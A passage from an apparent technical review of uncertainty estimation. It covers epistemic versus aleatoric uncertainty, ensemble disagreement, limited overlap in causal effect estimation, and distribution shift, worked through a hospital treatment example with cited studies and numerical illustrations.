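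Young replies that this concedes the point. Specifying which data would reduce the uncertainty makes reducibility relative to an acquisition class. If any data at all count, the definition adds nothing to the measure. Young also argues that people still build systems on the literal reading, even if few would defend it in print. Active-learning systems, which choose the cases to label next, respond to a high epistemic score by sampling more from the same distribution. Researchers validate epistemic scores by showing that the scores fall as the training set grows, and one widely used method includes that fall in its formula.

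There is good evidence that researchers validate epistemic uncertainty estimates by checking that they fall with more data. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty must, by definition, fall as the training set grows. It compares four versions of its system trained on different amounts of data and counts the decline as a success. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting aleatoric and epistemic estimates together, compares 10% of the training data with all of it on six datasets and treats the fall in the epistemic estimate as agreement with theory. Some researchers have also stated the claim literally. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) quotes a 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues as requiring that "if the sample size goes to infinity, all epistemic uncertainty should disappear".

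Young's criticism about active learning is weaker. A system that requests a label at X = 1 because the score there is high is choosing correctly, and the learners that Depeweg and colleagues tested could pick their points this way. The criticism applies when the pool of available cases has the same gap as the training data. This is fairly common in medicine, where a hospital can look up more of its old records but can't find treated patients among people it never treated.

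### How much data from elsewhere is enough

The contradiction is exact only if X = 1 never occurs in training. Suppose instead that a share η of the training cases has X = 1, and that a label there differs from J with probability ε. In the hospital version, η is the propensity. Young proves that after n training cases the epistemic term, in nats, lies between two bounds:

(c/2) · (1 − η(1 − 2ε)²)ⁿ ≤ EU(n) ≤ (1 − η(1 − 2√(ε(1 − ε))))ⁿ

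Here c is the initial epistemic uncertainty, which is 0.368 nats when ε is 0.1. For any η above zero, both bounds shrink towards zero as n grows, so the textbook definition holds with unlimited data.

Real data budgets are limited, though. The lower bound on the remaining uncertainty stays above c/4, a quarter of the original, as long as nη(1 − 2ε)² is at most ½. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 training cases, this holds for any share η up to 0.5/(10,000 × 0.64), or about 0.00008.

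This is because 10,000 records at that share contain only 0.8 cases with X = 1 on average, and there is a 46% chance that they contain none. The guarantee of a quarter is also cautious, since about 64% of the uncertainty remains on average across the possible numbers of cases. But one noisy label at X = 1 leaves only 40% of the original uncertainty, and three leave 11%. Three patients in a trial would therefore reduce the hospital's uncertainty more than 10,000 further records would. At a share of one in 1,000, which gives about ten relevant cases, the upper bound guarantees that no more than 5% remains.

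### Ensembles that agree too much or disagree for no reason

So far, the epistemic term has been computed exactly from a known problem. Young shows that estimating it from an ensemble's disagreement can overestimate or underestimate it.

In one experiment, Young trained networks on a long series of separate problems from the noisy construction, in which the true epistemic term is 0.368 nats. Each problem had a newly drawn J. The network received 12 coin flips from X = 0 and was scored on its prediction of a label at X = 1. Researchers train some networks this way so that they can make predictions from a new dataset without retraining. Young estimated the epistemic term by the mutual information among eight such networks, and repeated the experiment ten times. The estimate fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, although the true value had not changed.

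The estimate collapsed because the networks had learned the task well. The coin flips contain no information about J, so the best forecast is 0.5, and every network converged on it. The estimate would have been right only if half of the networks had predicted 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Training with the usual loss discourages this, because each of those networks would do worse on average than one that predicts 0.5. The early value of 0.231 had no better basis, since it came from the networks' random initial weights.

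Checking the forecasts against outcomes doesn't reveal the problem either. Across many problems of this kind, half of the labels at X = 1 are 1, as the networks predict. Their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so they are well calibrated, but their agreement hides that one more observation would settle most of the question.

The opposite failure occurs when the data leave some of a model's weights undetermined. Young took linear models with 60 weights and trained them on 20 cases without noise, so that many different settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights only in the 20 directions that affect the fit. In the other 40, each model keeps the random values it started with. If α is the standard deviation of those starting values, the variance among the models' predictions for a new input x* is

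α² ‖P x*‖²

where P x* is the part of x* that lies in the 40 undetermined directions. A Bayesian who believed beforehand that the true weights vary with standard deviation τ would report τ² ‖P x*‖². So the ensemble's figure is off by a factor of (α/τ)². With τ = 1, starting the models at α = 0.1 gives an uncertainty 100 times too small, and α = 10 gives one 100 times too large, from the same 20 cases. In simulations with 256 models, the measured variance typically differed from the formula by about 2%, and it matched the Bayesian answer only where α happened to equal τ.

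Jiménez and colleagues had already found that an ordinary ensemble's disagreement reflects only its random training choices. In Young's formula, the initial weights also determine the size of that disagreement. Young credits earlier work with a partial remedy, which requires knowing the prior that the true weights come from. If the initial weights are drawn from that prior and training keeps the models tied to them, the ensemble behaves like a set of Bayesian samples.

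### What the proofs rest on

These are toy problems in which all the ignorance is about one hidden bit, and everyone knows in advance that it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who thought beforehand that the drug had a 90% chance of working would put the epistemic term at 0.47 bits instead of 1. Ensembles in ordinary use also fall between Young's two cases, because they have limited training and carefully tuned starting weights, and the theorems do not show how large the error is there. A single counterexample can refute a definition, but it does not show how often real data have such a gap.

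Young offers a statistical test for gaps. If the training distribution carries no information about J, the epistemic term cannot fall as training cases accumulate, so a clear fall rules out a complete gap. The test gave the right answer in all 20 trial runs, ten on a problem with a gap and ten on one without. But Young could compute the epistemic term exactly, because the candidate curves and their prior probabilities were known. A hospital would have to estimate it, and an ensemble's estimate can fall to almost nothing while the true value does not change. The lack of a clear fall would also prove little, since uncertainty that more records could remove may shrink too slowly to notice.

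### Relative to a model, or to a purpose

Engineers had been arguing about the definition long before. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen wrote about the risk that structures fail. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. An uncertainty can therefore change category when the model changes. They hold that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model, a point that *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) also stresses.

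Young's construction suggests that classifying the uncertainty requires specifying the data source as well as the model. The hidden bit, its prior and the rules for the labels stay the same, yet the uncertainty at X = 1 is irreducible with one data source and trivial to remove with another.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still think the distinction is worth making, partly because epistemic uncertainty makes otherwise independent events dependent. Suppose two patients receive the new drug. If it is known to cure 50% of patients, the chance that both recover is 0.25. If it cures either 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which but both are equally likely, each patient still has a 50% chance of recovering. But the chance that both recover is now (0.01 + 0.81)/2, or 0.41, and so is the chance that neither does. A hospital that treated all its uncertainty as random noise would underestimate the risk of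 many failures at once.

Like Bickford Smith and colleagues, Kirchhof and colleagues find that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty have too many meanings. They list seven schools of thought and test some of them on a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two: the outcome is certain to be 1, or it is certain to be 0. Those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the candidates say it is at its maximum here, because the two could not disagree more. Those who define it as the number of remaining candidates say it is close to the minimum, because only two are left. For another group, it depends on how much training data lies near the input.

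This is the situation at X = 1 in Young's noiseless construction. Someone who counts candidates would reject the first premise of the inconsistency theorem and avoid the contradiction, but they would have to report almost no epistemic uncertainty about a drug that may cure everyone or no one.

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit worst when a system can ask questions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The uncertainty about the date is irreducible given only those words, but a follow-up question would remove it. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's account, it is epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both words as rough labels, particularly for choosing training cases, and would ask anyone who uses them to state exactly what they mean.

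Physicists have long used a different pair of terms. Statistical uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and systematic uncertainty persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the assumptions behind it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, treat this as a separate axis from aleatoric and epistemic, since one pair of terms describes where uncertainty comes from and the other describes its nature. Combining the two comes close to Young's division, with one addition:

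| What would reduce it | Young | Haußmann and colleagues | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same data | Sample-reducible epistemic | Statistical, epistemic | Only ten treated patients |
| Data from elsewhere | Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Systematic, epistemic | No treated patients |
| A better model | No category | Systematic, epistemic | A straight line fitted to a curve |
| Nothing, within the chosen model | Aleatoric | Systematic, aleatoric | Which patients recover when the rate is known |

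They put nothing in the category that is both statistical and aleatoric, because randomness in single outcomes does not shrink with sample size. The standard error of a recovery rate does shrink, but it is epistemic because it concerns the rate rather than a single outcome. Their scheme classes a change of population as systematic. Young has no category for a badly chosen model because the constructions assume that the true model is among the candidates.

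Haußmann and colleagues also argue that not everything depends on the model. A die roll is random only to someone who doesn't track the die's motion, so a more detailed model could turn that randomness into something learnable. Whether a patient recovers is probably similar. But under standard quantum mechanics, no model, however detailed, could predict the moment when a radioactive atom decays.

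## Insufficient overlap between treated and untreated cases

In the extreme case of poor overlap, no patient with features x has ever received a given drug. Often a few have, which is enough for software to compute an effect but too few for the estimate to be reliable.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, separate two versions of the overlap condition. Population overlap is the condition already described, a propensity e(x) above 0 and below 1, for every kind of patient who occurs. Strict overlap requires a fixed margin δ above zero, so that for everybody

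δ ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − δ

The margin matters when data are limited, because the propensity appears in a denominator. For n patients with features x, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

σ₁² / (n e(x)) + σ₀² / (n (1 − e(x)))

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the outcome with and without treatment. As e(x) approaches zero, the first term grows without limit.

### Common patients with hardly any treated examples

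Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with features x and treated only two of them. The true recovery rates are still 60% with treatment and 40% without. The standard error is √(0.24/998), or 0.016, for the untreated rate and √(0.24/2), or 0.35, for the treated rate. The variance of the estimated effect is the sum of the two variances, 0.00024 and 0.12, so nearly all of it comes from having only two treated patients.

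| Patients with features x | Treated | Untreated | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, good overlap | 500 | 500 | 0.03 |
| Common, poor overlap | 2 | 998 | 0.35 |
| Rare, good overlap | 4 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Absent from the data | 0 | 0 | None can be computed |

A thousand patients, only two of them treated, give no more information about the treatment's effect than eight patients split evenly between treated and untreated. But the hospital could double its information about the rare patients with eight more of them, while it would need another 1,000 of the common ones to do the same. A check for unfamiliar inputs would also miss the problem in the second row, because the training data contain many such patients.

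The hospital may not get even the standard error of 0.35, because calculating it requires the true recovery rates, which the hospital doesn't know. With two treated patients, the observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. There is a 52% chance that both recover or neither does, in which case the usual formula, p(1 − p)/n, gives a variance of zero for the treated rate. If both recover, the software reports an effect of +0.60 with a standard error of 0.016. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, warn that standard methods "tend to fail silently" when the effective sample is this small.

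### Missing by chance or by rule

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity* (another name for overlap), distinguish two reasons why a group can have no treated patients. The lack of overlap is structural if its patients cannot get the treatment, or in practice never do, as with penicillin for people with a known allergy to it. The lack is due to chance if they could have got the treatment but nobody in the sample did.

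The data can look the same whether a rule or chance explains the lack of overlap. Zivich and colleagues give an example in which 15 patients of one kind all received treatment. A rule may have required it, but if each patient had a 1% chance of going untreated, all 15 would still receive treatment 86% of the time. A larger sample narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle the question. If each patient has a 0.3% chance of being treated, there is still a 5% chance that a hospital with 1,000 such patients treats none of them. To tell a rule from chance, we need to know how doctors decide whom to treat.

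When overlap is missing only by chance, more data will eventually fix it, but the number of records needed grows in proportion to one over the propensity, as Young proved for the hidden-bit example. If a feature is continuous, such as exact age or body mass index, even more data can't fill every gap. Analysts then have to fill the gaps with a model that draws on similar patients, and assume that the model is right.

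When the lack of overlap is structural, Zivich and colleagues list other options. Analysts can exclude the group, or evaluate a policy that follows the rule, such as treating everybody except people with the allergy. They can also report a range of possible effects, or rely on a model to extrapolate. Excluding people with an allergy loses little useful information, since nobody plans to give them penicillin. Exclusion is less satisfactory when the rule is an age limit and the hospital wants to know whether to lift it.

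### More features, less overlap

Recording more features is the obvious defence against hidden confounding. Once the hospital in the frailty example records frailty, it can compare robust patients with robust patients and frail with frail, and it correctly finds no effect. With the same outcome noise, the variance at propensities of 0.75 and 0.25 is only a third higher than at a propensity of one half, because 1/0.75 + 1/0.25 is about 5.3 rather than 4.

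Suppose the records contained everything that doctors consider, in enough detail to predict each treatment decision. There would then be no hidden confounding, but every patient's propensity would be 0 or 1, so there would be no overlap.

Many small differences between treated and untreated patients can together cause poor overlap. If half of all patients are treated, and each of ten unrelated yes-or-no features is present in 55% of treated patients and 45% of untreated ones, every propensity is between 0.12 and 0.88. With 100 such features, only about half of the patients have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9, and with 400, about 7% do.

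D'Amour and colleagues proved a general version by asking what strict overlap would imply. If it holds, the treated and untreated groups cannot differ much on average. For p uncorrelated features with a standard deviation of 1, and with half of the patients treated, the average gap between the two groups' means is at most

√(1/(δ(1 − δ)) − 4) / √p

With δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. Assuming strict overlap with 10,000 such features therefore means assuming that doctors treated two almost identical groups differently. The bound applies to the population, so a bigger sample doesn't loosen it. It is looser when features are strongly correlated, as when many of them measure the same illness. Overlap can also hold if doctors' decisions depend on only a few of the recorded features.

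Some features are better left out of the analysis. Suppose patients are randomly assigned to one of two doctors, who provide the same care except that one gives the drug to 95% of their patients and the other to 5%. Adjusting for the doctor raises the variance fivefold and removes no bias. Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, proved that summarising the features never worsens overlap, and that it helps most when the summary discards information about who gets treated.

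They also described all the summaries of the features that remove as much confounding as the full set. These include the propensity score and the prognostic score, which predicts the outcome without treatment. The prognostic score gave the best overlap in a simplified setting with normally distributed features, and the largest improvements on partly simulated data. Using it eases the tension between removing confounding and preserving overlap but does not eliminate it, because analysts have to estimate the score, and errors in the estimate can reintroduce confounding.

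### Trimming and its price

The usual remedy for poor overlap is trimming, or discarding patients whose estimated propensity is close to 0 or 1. With many features, this can remove most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the best possible guess at who received treatment is right with probability A, the share of patients with a propensity between δ and 1 − δ is at most (1 − A)/δ. At 98% accuracy and δ = 0.1, analysts can keep no more than 20% of patients. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) reports that trimming removed 84–89% of a well-known job-training dataset, and that the remaining cases did not yield a precise estimate of the effect.

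Trimming also restricts the estimate to patients who could have been either treated or left untreated, and the effect may be different in the others. Ma and colleagues therefore estimate the effect separately in the two groups. Where overlap is good, they use ordinary intervals. Elsewhere, they assume a limit on how fast outcomes can change with the features and calculate worst-case bounds. Suppose doctors give a drug only up to the age of 80, and 60% of treated 80-year-olds recover. If the rate can change by at most two percentage points per year of age, between 50% and 70% of 85-year-olds would recover with treatment. The analyst then relaxes the limit until the conclusion no longer holds, and judges from the patients with good overlap whether outcomes could plausibly change that fast.

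Another option is to keep all patients but give most weight to those whose treatment was hard to predict. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) compared a method of this kind with a standard "doubly robust" estimator, which combines a model of outcomes with a model of treatment. As the share of simulated patients with propensities outside 0.05 to 0.95 rose from 1.8% to 29.9%, the doubly robust estimator's typical error rose from 0.12 to 0.46, while the first method's rose only from 0.10 to 0.14. The doubly robust intervals still contained the true effect about 95% of the time because they widened when the errors were large. Like trimming, the first method mostly estimates the effect for patients with good overlap, which is a drawback if effects differ between patients.

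### Using disagreement to withhold advice

For an individual patient, trimming means getting no recommendation. In a forerunner of the 2021 paper on ignorance, Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, proposed deciding when to withhold advice by how much models disagree about the effect. They treat poor overlap as a case of unfamiliar input. A network that predicts recovery with treatment learns from treated patients, and among those patients, features x occur with probability

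p(x | treated) = e(x) p(x) / P(treated)

If e(x) is close to zero, this probability is too, no matter how common x is overall. Predictions of the treated outcome should therefore diverge at x, even if predictions of the untreated outcome agree.

The method works as follows:

1. Train networks to predict the outcome with and without treatment. Some designs use two separate networks, and others share layers between the two predictions.
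2. During training, use dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Leave it on for predictions too, so that each run uses a slightly different network.
3. Run each patient through 100 times and compute the predicted effect each time.
4. Use the variance of these 100 effects as the epistemic score. With two separate networks, it is the sum of their variances, so one poorly informed network is enough to raise it.
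5. Withhold advice if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise recommend treatment if the average predicted effect is positive.

Jesson and colleagues adapted five network designs in this way. They also tested BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up many small decision trees and produces its own uncertainty estimates. They compared disagreement against trimming by propensity and against withholding advice at random.

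One of their datasets, CEMNIST, uses images of handwritten digits in place of patients:

| Digit | Images | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6,000 | about 670 | about 5,330 |
| 2 | about 670 | all | none |
| Each other digit | about 670 | about 330 | about 330 |

A good rule should reject the twos first, because the data contain no untreated twos. It should keep the nines, which have the most examples in total. But a propensity rule rejects nines early, because only one in nine received treatment. When the researchers withheld advice on half of the images, one of the networks gave wrong advice on 1.1% of the rest if they chose which images to withhold at random, 0.7% if they trimmed by propensity, and almost none if they used disagreement.

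The other tests used real features with simulated outcomes, so that the true effects were known. IHDP comes from a randomised trial of home visits to infants. It has 747 children and 25 features, and its makers created imbalance by removing the treated children of non-white mothers. ACIC 2016 has 4,802 cases and 58 features. In a third test, the researchers removed the children of unmarried mothers from the IHDP training data but not from the test data. For the design with two separate networks, the root-mean-square errors of the effect among the remaining cases were:

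| Dataset | Advice withheld | At random | By propensity | By disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP without unmarried mothers in training | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Disagreement also gave the lowest error for BART and the other four network designs on all three datasets.

This is good evidence that disagreement is a better reason to withhold advice than propensity alone, but weaker evidence that disagreement detects poor overlap, because the score also rises when a type of patient is rare in both groups. The researchers also designed CEMNIST to expose a flaw in propensity rules, which ignore the number of cases. A rule that counted treated and untreated examples would have kept the nines too, although counting is difficult when no two images are alike. The score also assumes there is no hidden confounding, whereas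 the group designed its 2021 interval to account for it.

### When the models agree anyway

Disagreement between fitted models can reveal poor overlap only if their predictions differ where one group has no cases. Dropout doesn't guarantee this. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for a common type of network with one hidden layer, if dropout isn't applied to the inputs, the variance of the predictions between any two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. Suppose doctors treated people in their forties and seventies but nobody in between. If the variance is low at ages 49 and 70, it must also be low at 60, even though nobody that age was treated.

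The reason is that each unit contributes to the variance in proportion to the square of its output, and between any two points a sum of such squares can fall but cannot rise above the larger of its values at those points. Networks with two or more hidden layers can produce higher variance between the points, but Foong and colleagues found that training often fails to achieve this. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) was more hopeful about deep networks, based on a related method. Jesson and colleagues' separate networks had five layers each, so the theorem does not rule out a useful warning from them.

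More recent tests in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) still give reason for caution. When networks with two hidden layers were trained on data with a gap in the middle, the spread of the dropout predictions stayed almost constant across the gap, while the uncertainty from two Bayesian methods rose there. In a second problem, with 10,000 training points around an empty region, the errors inside that region were large but the spread was no higher than elsewhere. Combining dropout networks from different random starts did make the uncertainty rise in the gap. These were toy problems, and the researchers call for more experiments before anyone rejects Monte Carlo dropout.

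*Inference at the data's edge* (Cho, Kim and Hazlett, 2024) tested BART on 1,000 simulated datasets in which a feature ranged from −3 to 1 in treated cases and from −2 to 3 in untreated cases. The true effect was the same everywhere. BART's intervals had nearly the same width throughout, and they missed the true effect too often where either group was absent. This is compatible with BART's good results in 2020, since a score can rank patients usefully even if its intervals are too narrow.

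Gaussian processes did better. They assume that cases with similar features have similar outcomes, and their uncertainty grows far from the data. Their intervals widened where a group was missing, though more than necessary. But the width depends on what the analyst assumes about the shape of the curve. When Cho and colleagues used a Gaussian process to forecast handgun background checks in Vermont, the rise after a court ruling looked unusual if the model allowed only a linear trend, but not if it allowed a quadratic one.

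Models can agree on an effect that none of them has estimated. In *Bayesian fusion forests for heterogeneous treatment effects on survival* (2026), one comparison method used boosted trees with treatment as one of many inputs. The trees never selected that input, so the estimated effect was exactly zero for everybody, with an interval of zero width. *GeoACE* (2026) combines five kinds of effect estimator but warns that even this cannot "restore unsupported counterfactuals".

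Newer selection methods also have trouble with poor overlap. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) presents a method meant to select trustworthy effect estimates while limiting the share of bad ones among them. In a stress test with five treatments and worsening overlap, that share exceeded the limit. The paper recommends building overlap checks into the method. A hospital can start more simply by printing the numbers of treated and untreated patients beside each estimate. For the 1,000 patients with features x, it would print 2 treated and 998 untreated.

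## Unfamiliar inputs and changed relationships

Counts of treated and untreated patients describe a hospital's past records. They are a poor guide to a new patient who comes from a different population. Researchers call any such difference between training and use a distribution shift, but the term covers three events that affect model disagreement differently:

| Event | Hospital example | Disagreement between models |
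|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input: a kind of case that never occurs in training | A model trained on adults receives a newborn | Often rises, but can stay low |
| Covariate shift: familiar kinds of case in new proportions | The new hospital has twice as many patients over 80 | Same for each kind of patient, though the average may change |
| Outcome shift: a new relation of outcome to input | Better nursing helps untreated patients with features x | Same as before |

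The probability of seeing features x together with outcome y is p(x) · p(y | x). Covariate shift changes p(x), and outcome shift changes p(y | x). Unfamiliar inputs are an extreme case of covariate shift. Their p(x) was zero in training, so the records contain no outcomes for them. In practice, covariate shift, outcome shift and unfamiliar inputs often occur together.

### New inputs, old labels

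Software for spotting unfamiliar inputs often relies on a classifier trained for another task. It treats an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's prediction is uncertain, or if the features the classifier computes from the input look unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both approaches measure the wrong thing. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels fits, not whether the input comes from a different distribution.

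A network that sorts pictures into aeroplanes, cats and trucks outputs three probabilities that must add up to 1, whatever the picture shows. During training, it learns features that separate cats from vehicles, perhaps fur and ears, which dogs also have. Training does not favour features that separate cats from dogs, because they would not help with the task.

Li and colleagues trained such a network on images from CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then showed it images of dogs and tried to detect them by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the average for the nearest class, relative to how much the features normally vary. They evaluated this with the AUROC (another name for the AUC), which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives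 1. The AUROC for dogs was 0.537, because their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Scores based on the network's predicted probabilities have the same problem, since the network computes those probabilities from the same features.

Uncertainty can also be high for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used the usual uncertainty scores to distinguish these photographs from images outside ImageNet's classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

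They also tested 14 image models with the uncertainty threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed. If 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, a detector like this would flag fewer than 40 of them, along with 495 familiar images.

Li and colleagues tested how much a better score could achieve. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet-trained networks, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They called this classifier an oracle because a real detector does not see the unfamiliar images in advance. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. With a much larger model trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect.

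Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more of the images. Even so, the oracle had information that real detectors lack. In a second experiment, they kept only the feature directions most useful for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. Directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so this improvement requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

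### The argument from unlimited data

Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to avoid these problems because it should grow with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues reply with an argument about what happens as data accumulate:

1. With unlimited training data, the range of plausible model parameters shrinks to a single setting.
2. Only one model is then left, so epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input.
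3. Unfamiliar inputs still exist.
4. So epistemic uncertainty, even if computed perfectly, is a different quantity from unfamiliarity.

They illustrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept a trained network's features fixed and put a probability distribution only on the weights of a new final layer. As the training set grew, that distribution narrowed, and detection of unfamiliar images worsened until it was close to that of a single model.

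The first step doesn't always hold. In Young's hidden-bit problem, unlimited data from one source don't change the uncertainty about another kind of case. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the more ordinary example of a model with two features, one of which hardly varies in training. The data can't show how much that feature matters, so both high and low weights for it remain plausible. Models with different weights would disagree about a patient with a new value of the feature.

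Still, one case in which epistemic uncertainty vanishes while some inputs remain unfamiliar is enough to show that uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different. How often this happens in practice depends on the model and on what its training data leave undetermined.

### Disagreement as a ranking

Disagreement can nonetheless rank many unfamiliar images well. In 2025, Hofman and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to separate its images from those of three other datasets. The AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.87. The 2026 *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues found the following for ensembles:

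| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Five other datasets | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, chosen to resemble the training classes | 0.72 |
| ImageNet | NINCO, also similar to the training classes | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist, photographs of plants and animals | 0.82 |

These results depend on the models being able to differ from one another. In the same benchmark, a less compute-intensive kind of ensemble, whose members share part of one network, had an AUROC of about 0.50 on CIFAR-10, no better than chance.

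Such results are compatible with the failure on dogs, since a method can do well on average over a benchmark and still fail on a particular kind of input. Hofman and colleagues themselves cited Li and colleagues in 2025 and warned that the ranking of methods depends on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. A hospital could reasonably use disagreement to decide which cases a specialist should look at first, but it could not infer from low disagreement that a case is familiar.

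In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) introduced the term "distributional uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from a mismatch between training and test data. They separated it from noise in the data and from uncertainty about the model's parameters. Jiménez and colleagues include it under the same name in their list of five sources of epistemic uncertainty.

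Estimating it requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. Li and colleagues examined three ways of supplying one:

- Outlier exposure trains the model to be uncertain on a chosen set of outside images. This improved detection of most new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which a model should be able to handle.
- An extra "none of these" class works if its examples resemble what comes later. A network for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as outsiders. It often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
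- A density model estimates how common an input is in the training distribution and flags rare ones. But an input can be rare without coming from elsewhere.

A one-dimensional example of theirs shows that a better density model can be a worse detector. Familiar cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for familiar cases is highest at 0, so a detector based on it flags unusually low values as well as high ones, and its AUROC is 0.86. A density centred far to the left fits the familiar cases badly, but it ranks high values as the most suspicious, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. The best detector compares how likely an input is under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and a model of the training data gives only the first.

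### Familiar patients in new proportions

In a pure covariate shift, a prediction for patients with features x remains as good as it was, because their outcomes still follow the same probabilities. Average accuracy can still fall if the hospital now sees more of the patients for whom the model was always weak.

The disagreement score for a given kind of patient doesn't change either. Slavutsky and Blei point out that a standard Bayesian network bases its distribution over weights on the training data alone, so new patients' features cannot alter it. Models drawn from that distribution may still disagree more about some patients than others. If people over 80 were rare in training and the new hospital has many of them, the average score may rise because more patients have high scores, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

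A large shift in the inputs isn't necessarily harmful. Slavutsky and Blei compare two training sets for a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from an S-shaped curve. Suppose the chance of recovery falls with age and passes 50% at 60. A model trained on people aged 50 to 70 has data from the ages where the prediction switches, so it should do well on all ages if the curve has the assumed shape. A model trained only on people under 30 and over 90 has no data from those ages and may put the switch at a badly wrong age. A check based on distance from the training data would flag the new inputs in both cases, but only the second model is likely to fail.

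Their method makes the prior, the starting distribution over weights, depend on the new patient's features as well as the training data. To prepare the model for unseen shifts, they train it on many small random samples of the records, so the mix of patients varies by chance from sample to sample. They report better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than existing methods under covariate shift. The method does not address outcome shift, in which a new patient's features may look ordinary.

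The usual remedy for covariate shift is reweighting. If people over 80 make up 10% of the training records and 20% of the new hospital's patients, each of them counts double when the analyst refits the model, and everyone else counts 0.89 times. A group's weight is its share of the new hospital's patients divided by its share of the training records, so analysts can compute it without knowing any outcomes at the new hospital. Some prediction intervals for shifted data use the same ratio. But reweighting cannot make up for groups missing from the training records, and if the records include only a few patients from a group, their large weights make the estimates unstable.

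### The same features, a different risk

Outcome shift can occur without any change in the recorded inputs. Take the patients with features x again, and let the outcome be a serious complication. The risk depends on how severe the illness is, which nobody records. It is 0.2 in mild cases and 0.8 in severe ones. In the training records, 20% of these patients are severe cases, so their overall risk is

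0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

At the hospital that uses the model, 60% are severe:

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56

For patients with features x, models trained on plenty of records all predict a risk of 0.32 at both hospitals, so their disagreement stays near zero even though the true risk has risen by 24 percentage points. A detector of unfamiliar inputs does not flag these patients either. The predictions are wrong even if the two hospitals have exactly the same number of patients of every recorded type.

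Severity affects the risk in the same way at both hospitals. If both recorded severity, a model could predict 0.2 for mild cases and 0.8 for severe ones and be right at both. The difference between the hospitals would then be a covariate shift, which the analyst could see by counting severe cases. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or outcome shift therefore depends partly on which variables the hospitals record. If doctors also chose treatments by severity, unrecorded severity would be a hidden confounder as well.

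Outcomes from the second hospital reveal the problem quickly. Among 50 patients with features x, the model predicts 16 complications, give or take about three, but about 28 will occur. If other patients' risks have risen similarly, the model may still rank patients in the right order, so checking only the ranking could miss the change. This resembles the drift that Kopanitsa saw in deployed clinical systems.

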